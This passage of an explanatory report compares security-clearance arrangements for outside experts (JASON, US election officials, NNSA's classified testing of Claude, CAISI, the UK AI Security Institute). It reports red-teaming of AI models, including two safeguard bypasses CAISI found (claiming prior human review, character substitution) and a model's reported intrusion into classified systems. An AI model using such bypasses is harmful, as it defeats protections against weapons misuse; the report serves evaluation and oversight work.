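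The effect on scientists' willingness to advise is harder to establish. Many were angry, but leading physicists still joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee in 1957 and founded JASON in 1960. Candour probably suffered more than recruitment. After 1954 an adviser who opposed a weapon had reason to fear that officials might later cite the advice in a case against him, even though the commissioners had said their decision did not rest on such advice.

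In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. She concluded that the commission had broken its own rules and run an unfair process. Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without regaining his clearance.

### JASON's summers

Agencies already used summer programmes to borrow academics without hiring them. In the 1950s the NSA, which makes and breaks codes, needed clearances for a mathematics programme called SCAMP. NSA's *Security Clearances for SCAMP* records that 14 people had received interim Secret clearances, which were valid only for that programme and did not cover cryptologic material. One was Stanislaw Ulam, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos. Although he had been trusted with secret weapons work for years, the agency ruled him ineligible for a cryptologic clearance.

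JASON gave the government a permanent way to borrow physicists. It began in 1960, when a group of mostly young physicists spent part of the summer working together on defence problems, with money from the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA. Several had been consulting separately for weapons laboratories and defence firms. Older physicists who had worked on wartime projects, including John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner, supported the idea and connected the younger group with officials. The name refers to the hero of the Greek myth.

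JASON's members choose their successors. They look for academics with strong research records, usually early or midway through their careers, and invite the promising ones to take part before admitting them. Physicists still make up a large part of the group, but it has added biologists, chemists, computer scientists and others. Recruits go through the usual clearance process, and members generally hold Top Secret clearances, many with access to SCI. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, administers the group under contract. A professor who joins JASON therefore does so through a cleared organisation with rooms approved for classified work, and keeps her university job.

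Agencies submit questions to JASON in advance, and its members choose the ones they can usefully study. In June the members gather in La Jolla, California, where officials and outside specialists brief them, often at a classified level. Small teams then work for six or seven weeks, calling briefers back when something seems inconsistent, and write reports for the sponsoring agencies. The sponsor usually decides whether to publish a report.

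The arrangement has given the members influence on questions in which the government's own laboratories had a stake. In 1995 a JASON team concluded that the United States could keep its existing nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, shortly before President Clinton announced support for a complete test ban. The weapons laboratories could not dismiss the team as uninformed, since its members had seen the classified evidence. But clearances also tied the group to policies that many of the members' colleagues rejected. During the Vietnam War members helped devise a barrier of electronic sensors against North Vietnamese supply routes, and protesters later picketed some of them at their universities.

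### Two lost contracts

In 2002 DARPA asked JASON to admit three people it had chosen. JASON refused because its members had always chosen new members themselves, and DARPA ended its support. Tony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, thought the group had too many physicists and had failed to keep up with newer fields. His criticism had some merit, but a sponsor that can appoint its advisers can also appoint people who will agree with it. Another Pentagon office took over the contract within months, and JASON kept control of its membership.

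The second break came in the spring of 2019, when the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract. It instead offered a contract for a single study, without the arrangement that let other agencies order their own studies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The change affected agencies such as the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which had commissioned JASON studies. The Pentagon office responsible would not discuss its reasons.

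The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, kept the group going. It awarded a $5 million contract for three studies that June and extended it for up to a year in 2020, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Members of Congress from both parties had objected in writing that the cancellation would deprive several agencies of "sober and sound advice", and the defence act signed on 20 December 2019 directed the Pentagon to restore an arrangement like the old one.

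Congress also ordered the NNSA to have JASON study the W87-1, a planned missile warhead, according to Defense Daily. The Federation of American Scientists noted that lawmakers expected the Pentagon's acquisition office to take over the restored contract. JASON survived 2019 because, over decades, it had gained supporters in Congress and more than one client.

JASON was still working through MITRE in March 2026, when it completed a congressionally required study of how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons. JASON's summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), concludes that the metal appears to be aging slowly and that the changes seen so far do not cast doubt on current weapons performance. It also advises the NNSA to establish the capacity to make new plutonium cores in case problems appear later.

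The NNSA tried to keep even this unclassified summary from the public, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). The full text came out in August. The Union, which opposes the NNSA's plans, argues that the findings undercut the agency's case for urgently making new cores. JASON members can reach an unwelcome conclusion but may have to rely on others to get it published.

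### What JASON concluded about AI

JASON published two studies of AI in 2017. The Pentagon had asked for the first, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. JASON credited the field's recent progress to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large datasets, and expected it to matter a great deal to the military. It warned that such systems were hard to verify and debug and that accountability for their behavior was hard to establish. It urged the Pentagon to fund research on making them reliable enough for weapons and other critical uses.

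JASON dismissed artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able to handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, as a small part of the field that attracted more attention than its results justified. It also reported that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI uninformed. Its warning about reliability has held up well, but it underestimated general systems, since within six years companies had made general-purpose models the centre of the industry. Clearances helped little here because the relevant evidence was in open research and inside companies.

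The second study, *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*, was for federal health officials. JASON saw promise in AI for reading medical images and for using data from phones and other personal devices. It cautioned that poor data could hold the field back and that new tools needed rigorous testing in the conditions where doctors would use them.

### Bomb physicists and AI safety researchers

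The wartime physicists had a sponsor from the start. Most civilian scientists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California under an army contract, so the government had provided a job, a reason for access and a fenced site before anyone reviewed their files. A researcher at an AI safety nonprofit has to find each of these separately. JASON's example suggests that she would need a standing contract backed by a cleared organisation, but would not need to become a government employee.

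Urgency helped the physicists get clearances as much as their employment did. The Secretary of War had told Groves to save even a single day if possible, and Groves told everyone on the project to telephone him directly about anything that might delay the bomb. An official under that kind of pressure will take risks on people. Officials may eventually face similar pressure over AI, and the reserve schemes proposed since 2025 assume that they will. But no one today has both Groves's deadline and his power to overrule the security officers.

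A physicist who wanted to work on a bomb in 1943 also had nowhere else to go. AI researchers can join a company that pays far more than the government and study the most advanced models there without waiting for a clearance. The companies own those models, whereas the army controlled nearly everything important to the American bomb. An agency that clears an outside AI researcher may still have to ask a company to let her examine the system she is supposed to assess.

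The physicists also produced most of the secrets they needed clearances to see. Their need to know was obvious because the project could not continue without them. An AI safety researcher usually wants to see secrets that other people produced, such as intelligence on a hacking group or the details of a weapon, and must persuade the people who control those secrets that seeing them would improve her work.

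JASON seems the easier model to copy because its members are part-time outsiders who stay cleared between crises, but it had senior supporters of a kind that few AI safety researchers have. When it started in 1960, these older colleagues had worked on secret projects during the war and advised the government since, and they could tell officials which of the younger physicists to trust.

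## Clearing state election officials after 2016

State election officials ran voter rolls and counted ballots. Unlike the physicists' work at Los Alamos, none of this was secret, and until 2016 hardly anyone thought it required access to intelligence. In January 2017, after Russian hackers had probed election systems across the country, the US government decided to clear some of these officials. Eighteen months later, 43 of the 100 officials it counted as eligible held full clearances and another 44 held interim ones.

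### Warnings without a reason to act

In July 2016 election staff in Illinois noticed unusual traffic leaving the state's voter registration site, from which hackers were copying data. On 18 August the FBI sent state computer staff an alert that listed internet addresses linked to the attack but did not mention Russia. By the end of August Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had concluded that Russia had tried to get into systems in all 50 states, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). The committee found no evidence that anyone had changed votes.

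Most state election officials knew none of this. Their computer staff saw the FBI's list as a few more suspect addresses among the thousands that constantly probe state networks, and very few passed it on. Many election officials first heard of Russia's role from the press or from a Senate hearing in June 2017. That September, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told each state directly for the first time whether hackers had targeted it.

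Secrecy was only part of the problem. On 15 August 2016, a month after the Illinois breach, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson told state officials on a call that he knew of no specific or credible threat to election systems. He later said he did not think his department had known about the breach by then. Officials on that call would not have learned much more if they had held clearances. Clearances might have helped in the autumn, when the intelligence was better, but DHS often did not know whom to phone. Kirstjen Nielsen, who became secretary in late 2017, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2018) that the department now had a contact in every state, which it had not had in 2016.

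On 6 January 2017 Johnson designated election systems as critical infrastructure, a category that also includes dams and banks and whose operators get priority for federal help. State officials had told him the day before that they still had reservations, and many feared a federal takeover of elections. The designation also required DHS to grant clearances to election officials so they could receive classified warnings, according to the DHS inspector general's audit *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019).

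### From none to 92

In June 2017 no chief state election official held a clearance. DHS planned to sponsor up to three people in each state, about 150 in total. By February 2018 it had approved officials in more than 20 states, according to WGBH's *Election chiefs straddle the line between sounding the alarm and being alarmist* (2018). A month later Nielsen told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that about 20 people had full clearances.

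Progress was faster after that. DHS OIG counted 87 officials with full or interim clearances in July 2018. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put the number at 92 in August, three months before the midterm elections, but did not separate full clearances from interim ones. Neither report gives a later count, so they do not show how many officials held clearances at the 2020 election.

The 43 full clearances took an average of four months, and the slowest took nine. Interim clearances took about two months. The four-month average leaves out the 44 people whose cases were still open, and slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. This may be why the average looks short for a time when the government's backlog of investigations was near its peak. One federal election official told the auditors that his clearance had taken more than a year.

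Another agency carried out the background investigations, to the same standard as for federal employees, but DHS did control the office that handled the requests. Four people there dealt with about 5,000 state, local and tribal officials of all kinds. That bottleneck seems to have been the easiest part of the delay to avoid. DHS had put election officials ahead of applicants from other sectors, and by late 2018 it was discussing moving their cases to a different office.

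The department was also slow to begin. More than half of the 43 officials received their full clearances after Nielsen testified in March 2018. No case took longer than nine months, so those officials' cases cannot have started before about June 2017, five months after the designation.

Even a complete programme would have covered few of the people who run American elections. The country has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, and Wisconsin alone has 1,853 local clerks who conduct the vote.

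### One-day read-ins

DHS found a way to brief state election officials before their clearances arrived. Federal agencies arranged classified briefings for February 16 and 18, 2018, when the officials were due in Washington for their associations' winter conferences. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community to Brief Election Officials* reported that the briefings were for officials from every state. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence told CyberScoop that the agencies had given people "a one-time limited read-in for a specific briefing", so attendance did not mean everyone had a clearance.

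More than 60 state election directors and staff from 43 states attended the session for their association. The material was classified Secret, so attendees did not see the most sensitive intelligence. A month later, Nielsen told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that DHS could now brief the appropriate state officials the same day it had information to share, even if they lacked clearances.

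For a single urgent warning, a read-in can therefore do nearly everything a clearance does, and in hours instead of months. It is less useful to an official who needs to follow a threat as it develops. If she is read in on a Friday, she has no right to see the next report on Monday, and she may not repeat what she heard to the uncleared technician who would have to act on it. Because access is so brief, one-day read-ins would also be a poor fit for an AI evaluator who needs several weeks to test a model against classified facts.

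### Declassifying the warning

A government can also remove the secrets from information so that it can share it with people who have no clearance. DHS asked intelligence agencies to declassify warnings quickly or to supply "tearlines", shortened versions that leave out the sensitive details. Such warnings can reach thousands of local officials, whereas the clearance programme could reach three per state.

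DHS could not declassify other agencies' intelligence, however, and had to wait for the agency that had classified it to do so. State officials and DHS's partners told DHS OIG that releasing technical clues, such as the internet addresses a hacker was using, could take more than two weeks, by which time the clues were too old to act on.

Removing classified details from a warning could also remove the reason to pay attention to it, as it had in 2016. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence therefore wanted technical staff to get the unclassified addresses and a few senior officials in each state to have clearances, so that those officials could learn why a particular threat mattered. The committee also urged agencies to declassify as much of that context as they could.

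In the autumn of 2019, CISA, the DHS agency that had taken over election security, tried private cybersecurity firms as a third source. Two firms briefed election officials online using intelligence the firms had gathered themselves, and nobody needed a clearance or had to travel to a secure room.

Officials might sometimes act without seeing any evidence. In October 2018, Chris Krebs, who ran DHS's cybersecurity work, said he was confident that uncleared officials would start dealing with a threat if he asked them to (Route Fifty, 2018). Their trust in him would substitute for a clearance, but only while the request came from someone they trusted in that way.

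### What officials thought of the briefings

Amy Cohen, who led the association of state election directors, told senators that it would be naive to say the February briefing had answered every question. She still called it "incredibly valuable", partly because it showed that federal agencies took election officials' concerns seriously. Some state and local officials, however, told DHS OIG that they had attended a classified briefing and heard only what the news media had already reported.

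DHS gave 97 classified briefings to state and territorial officials and 193 to local officials before the 2018 elections. For *Election Security* (2020), GAO interviewed election officials in eight states. Officials in two states said the briefings gave them helpful context about cyber threats, while officials in two others said the briefings contained only public information. One state had learned of foreign threats from a federal indictment of Russian intelligence officers in July 2018. Eight states are too few to settle how useful the briefings were, but the complaint matches what the inspector general had heard two years earlier.

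A RAND review, summarised by GAO, found that the briefings did not always recommend actions officials could take, and that DHS did not always provide an unclassified version. Without one, an election director could be unable to explain the problem to her own computer staff.

Some of the disappointment was probably unavoidable. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed that people new to classified information expect clear answers but find that intelligence is often ambiguous, and that at the Secret level they are likely to see only limited context. Faster clearances would not have prevented this disappointment, because these officials already had access and were unhappy with the information they received.

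### Where the trust came from

Early dealings between DHS and the states went badly. Officials in one state found that the DHS staff assigned to them knew nothing about the state and were reading from a spreadsheet. Others complained that the department did not understand how an election differs from a power grid.

Access alone did not restore trust. In April and May 2018, two months after the read-ins, state and local officials told DHS OIG that lack of trust was the main obstacle to asking the department for help. By early 2020, officials in seven of the eight states that GAO contacted were very satisfied with CISA's election work, and officials in five states said the relationship had improved markedly since 2017.

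Most of the help that state election officials praised was unclassified. CISA scanned their networks for free, ran exercises, answered their calls and sent staff to their conferences. It also paid for an information-sharing centre for election offices, which every state joined. Matt Crane, a former county clerk in Colorado, had worried that the federal government would go too far. In Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), he said that Krebs and his colleague Matt Masterson won him over by "drawing clear lines in the sand" about the limits of their role. Crane later worked for CISA as a contractor.

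The clearances and read-ins mainly gave officials a formal right to hear from the intelligence agencies. They may also have helped build trust, as Cohen's testimony suggests, but repeated practical help seems to have contributed more. DHS had to trust the states too, because it relied almost entirely on them to report hackers' scans of their systems and needed election officials to teach it how voting worked. State and local officials held 24 of the 29 seats on the council that coordinated the effort. Independent AI researchers also have expertise to offer, but they seldom control a system that federal officials have to protect.

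### After 2025

The federal side of the partnership shrank quickly in 2025. On 5 February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, CBS News reported, and CISA began reviewing every election security position and programme. CyberScoop reported that DHS also ended its funding for the election information-sharing centre, and that the nonprofit running it told members it could no longer support the centre. The centre later continued with paying members. NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reports that most of CISA's election security staff resigned or lost their jobs in 2025.

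In November 2025, for the first time in years, CISA did not open its Election Day situation room. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had pulled back from sharing sensitive information with the agency. Some companies feared that DHS might expose details of their weaknesses or use those details against them. CISA replied that it still gave election officials timely intelligence and expertise, and that under President Biden it had exceeded its legal authority.

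States replaced some of the lost services, but not the intelligence. Pennsylvania turned to its state police and local cybersecurity experts, and other states paid private companies for network scans. Steve Simon, a former president of the secretaries of state's association, said there was no alternative to the federal government for classified briefings, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). Even an official who still held a valid clearance would receive no classified information unless a federal agency chose to brief her.

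Relations were worse by the summer of 2026. On a call in August, Democratic election officials criticised DHS leaders for weak support (Nissenbaum 2026, *‘I don’t trust you’*). CISA then renewed its help, but some officials said it came too late to prepare for the November midterms (DiMolfetta 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day.

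Denise Merrill, Connecticut's former secretary of state, led the opposition to the critical infrastructure designation in 2017 and later saw states come to value the partnership. "It took us years," she told Votebeat. She thought rebuilding it would take generations, if it happened at all.

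## Nuclear weapons experts testing Claude with classified knowledge

In April 2024 US government nuclear weapons experts began testing whether Anthropic's AI model Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They worked with the Energy Department's laboratories and its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, and ran the tests in a Top Secret computing environment. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to take part in such an evaluation. Unlike state election officials, who needed access to the government's secrets before they could use them, an AI company can supply its model to people who already hold clearances, so the secrets can stay where they are.

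### Why outsiders cannot write the answer key

An evaluator testing what a model knows has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chatbots can write fluent nonsense about physics, and an evaluator who misses the errors may report a danger that does not exist. She may also dismiss an answer as textbook material when it contains a detail that no textbook has. To avoid both mistakes when testing a model on nuclear weapons, she needs knowledge that is secret by law.

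Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it exists. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it, and it stays secret until an official decides to release it. The Energy Department applies the rule even to people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist who worked out a design at home from textbooks would be creating Restricted Data.

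The courts have never fully settled whether the rule can bind private citizens in this way. In 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, an American magazine, not to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb that a writer without a clearance had compiled largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on it. The government reads the Act as barring an uncleared researcher from assembling the correct answers for a test of an AI model's knowledge of weapon design, and few AI researchers would want to challenge that reading in court. People who work with those answers generally need the Energy Department's Q clearance.

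The law also restricts where a test can take place. If a model produced a correct design detail that the government had not released, the reply would presumably be Restricted Data, so the testers need computers approved to hold whatever the model writes. In June 2026, NNSA announced that it and Amazon Web Services had set up a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data (NNSA 2026). This could make similar tests easier to run.

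### What NNSA told the company

The testers used red teaming, in which experts look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had prepared for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The pilot later added the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran until February 2025. In October 2024, during the pilot, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models for safety in classified settings.

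Anthropic revealed the pilot in November 2024 but withheld the findings because they were sensitive. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the company planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Anthropic must therefore have known something about the results, though it is unclear how much. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the project without giving any red-teaming results and acknowledges that NNSA had to keep certain information classified.

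After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which were signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company's team. An engineer could use the indicators to build a filter without learning the weapons science behind them.

This worked better than the FBI's stripped-down warning to state computer staff in 2016, which gave them little reason to act. Anthropic already wanted to block dangerous conversations and only needed to know which ones to look for.

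### A classifier tested on invented conversations

Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025. It was a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. The company's policy and safeguards teams had built it from NNSA's indicators.

NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic took examples from NNSA and generated more, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the prompt's correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. It produced more than 300 prompts in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

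The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been concerning (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

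Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on 80 of them (0.98^80 ≈ 0.2). At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 20,000 false alarms. The reported detection rate may also be too high. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the invented prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. A classifier usually does better on prompts it was trained on, so any overlap between the two sets would have raised the detection rate.

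The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running.

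Uncleared staff can find this kind of false alarm, because they can recognise a chat about the news. Missed conversations are harder to find, because a question that looks like ordinary engineering to Anthropic's reviewers might worry a weapon designer, and the company would have to ask NNSA to find out. Classified knowledge therefore helps most with the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed, and with any dangerous questions that nobody thought to include in the test.

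### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

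In March a court suspended the orders in a ruling that bound the Energy Department and other agencies (Kilpatrick, *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*). In August a California judge ruled that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a month later a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

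It is unclear whether NNSA kept testing Claude during the dispute. The weapons experts' clearances were never in question, but the experts could not test a model the government had told them to stop using.

### What is secret about other threats

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. For other threats from AI, outsiders can do more of the testing, and classified information is mostly about what adversaries want and what they already have.

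| Threat | Often classified | Mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Weapon designs, production of weapons material, other states' programmes | Reactor physics, nuclear medicine, policy |
| Cyberattacks | Adversaries' intentions and methods, flaws that agencies know about but have not disclosed, the defences of secret networks | Published software flaws, open-source code, hacking exercises |
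| Biological weapons | Intelligence on who wants such weapons and how far they have got, gaps in defences | Most of the underlying biology, tests of laboratory knowledge |
| Foreign AI | Intelligence on laboratories, unreleased models and military uses | Released models, research papers, developers' published test scores |

Cyber evaluators can check most of their results without classified information, because an attack on a test computer either succeeds or fails. They can also use ordinary tools. Researchers have shown that weaker, widely available models can find software flaws about as reliably as much more publicised ones, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Without classified information, however, evaluators cannot tell whether a hostile state already knows of a flaw, in which case the model adds little to that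 state's abilities. They also cannot test the model on the government's most sensitive networks.

Intelligence agencies tested Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, on classified systems. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this claim to the head of the NSA. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a milder account, which an unnamed official gave the Associated Press. The official said Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The difference matters for judging the danger because many flaws are hard to exploit. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and people without access to the test cannot tell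 which account is more accurate.

Biology has no born-secret rule, and scientists publish most of the relevant research in journals. Companies can therefore hire outside experts to test a model and publish many of the results. Anthropic's system card for two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes experts' ratings of how much Mythos helped in planning a biological or chemical attack. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

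The card shows that the chemists disagreed, so readers can ask whether the third one used the model badly or set a higher standard. NNSA's experts may have disagreed about Claude just as sharply, but the public has no record of it. Intelligence would still improve the biological assessment, because a model that saves experts time is a greater threat if a capable group is actively seeking a weapon. A company's outside experts would not normally know whether such a group exists.

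Anyone can test a foreign AI model once its developer has released it, and the US government has tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. An outside researcher could measure V4 as well as a government one could, but would have to guess about its successor. Released models may lag behind the ones a laboratory uses internally, and researchers can learn little from a test score about what a foreign army plans to do with the technology. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of setting priorities for intelligence on foreign AI.

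### CAISI's agreements with the companies

No single agency holds all this knowledge. The agencies that hold parts of it can take part in testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In August 2024 NIST announced the institute's first agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after their release.

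On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements cover testing before and after release and allow some of it in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Experts can thus use their own agencies' secrets in a test, and CAISI doesn't have to employ them.

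Developers may also supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so testing an ordinary version may not show what the model could explain to someone who got past its refusals. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became director of CAISI in 2026 and lost the post four days later, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His company experience qualified him to judge frontier models, but it also made officials suspicious of him. An agency that wants people who have worked on the most advanced models will keep running into this problem.

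CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. It may lose some of its testing to the NSA, which took the lead on a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking skills in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Horizon thinks the Energy Department's laboratories could also plausibly do some of the work, since they already have many scientists, experience evaluating models, and facilities for classified tests.

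### Checking a secret result

Scientists usually trust a result because others can repeat the experiment or find fault with it. Researchers without clearances cannot do this with NNSA's tests of Claude. If the testers asked poor questions, Claude would have seemed safer than it was, and nobody outside would have noticed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the government's testing. A company can therefore advertise that the government tested its model without the public learning how the model did.

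Published evaluations also have plenty of faults, but outsiders can look for them. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined the system card for two earlier Anthropic models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with older ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. The centre had no comparable document to examine for the nuclear tests.

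Defenders of classified testing can reply that the testers could publish an unclassified proxy, a safer test of an ability close to the dangerous one. This works fairly well in biology. For Anthropic's system card, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, which suggests that the model had given the generalists much of the expertise they lacked. Because the task was defensive, Anthropic could describe it publicly, and another group could run a similar test.

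The reply also holds for tests of a model's safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI's evaluators found that users could get around Claude's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by replacing some characters with others. Anthropic fixed both problems. Finding them required no knowledge of weapons, so a researcher without a clearance could have done it, and could check whether the fixes had worked.

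A proxy test is less convincing for measuring how much a model knows about weapon design. Suppose NNSA gave ten models both a secret test and a public test of general nuclear physics, and the two tests ranked the models in the same order. NNSA could publish the physics test and report the match. Outsiders could then run the public test on an eleventh model, but they would have to take the match on trust, and it might not hold for a model trained on different data. Developers could also train their models on the published questions. Making the public test more like the secret one would make it more accurate but bring it closer to Restricted Data. Even the industry's own nuclear group releases material only after expert review, because of the risk of spreading dangerous information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

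The objection is therefore strongest for weapon design and for claims about secret networks, such as Warner's. A second cleared team could repeat those tests even if the public could not, much as JASON's physicists reviewed the classified evidence on nuclear testing in 1995. For Claude, the team would need Q clearances, access to the model, and members who know enough about machine learning to judge whether NNSA's testers had drawn out all the knowledge in the model.

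## The UK AI Security Institute and its access to the security services

When Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce began work in June 2023, its parent department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. By September the Taskforce had a team of such researchers, and the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. It later became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release and has about 200 staff. The Taskforce is the clearest case of AI safety researchers entering a state's security system within months, and many of them seem to have done so without a high clearance.

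### Eleven weeks in 2023

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Taskforce and reported jointly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the science secretary. When he arrived, its only researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate that April to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. They came from DeepMind, Microsoft and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. By October the total was 150 years, according to Hogarth's second progress report, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. These totals are only a rough guide to the team's size, since ten people with five years each would make 50.

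The advisory board brought together AI researchers and national-security officials who would not normally have met. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend. Among the officials were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Hogarth did not say whether Bengio or Christiano held a clearance, but the board gave them direct access to the officials whose trust they would need, which Joan Petrie, the invented researcher with an inactive clearance, never had.

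The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It had just over 30 technical researchers in 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. It is still a directorate of the science department, a civilian ministry.

### British vetting levels

The department responsible for a post decides what vetting its holder needs. The government's guide, *National security vetting*, describes several clearance levels, of which four matter most here. The residence periods in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page.

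| Level | What it allows | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | May affect the checks |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts near people, places or information that terrorists might target | BPSS, questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | 2 years or more |
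| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET, including codeword material | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 10 years or more |

The employer carries out the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check, which is not a formal clearance, so a new recruit does not have to join the national vetting queue. Someone with only a Security Check cannot read TOP SECRET codeword material, even under supervision. Codeword material is roughly the British equivalent of American compartmented intelligence.

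### Waiting for UK Security Vetting

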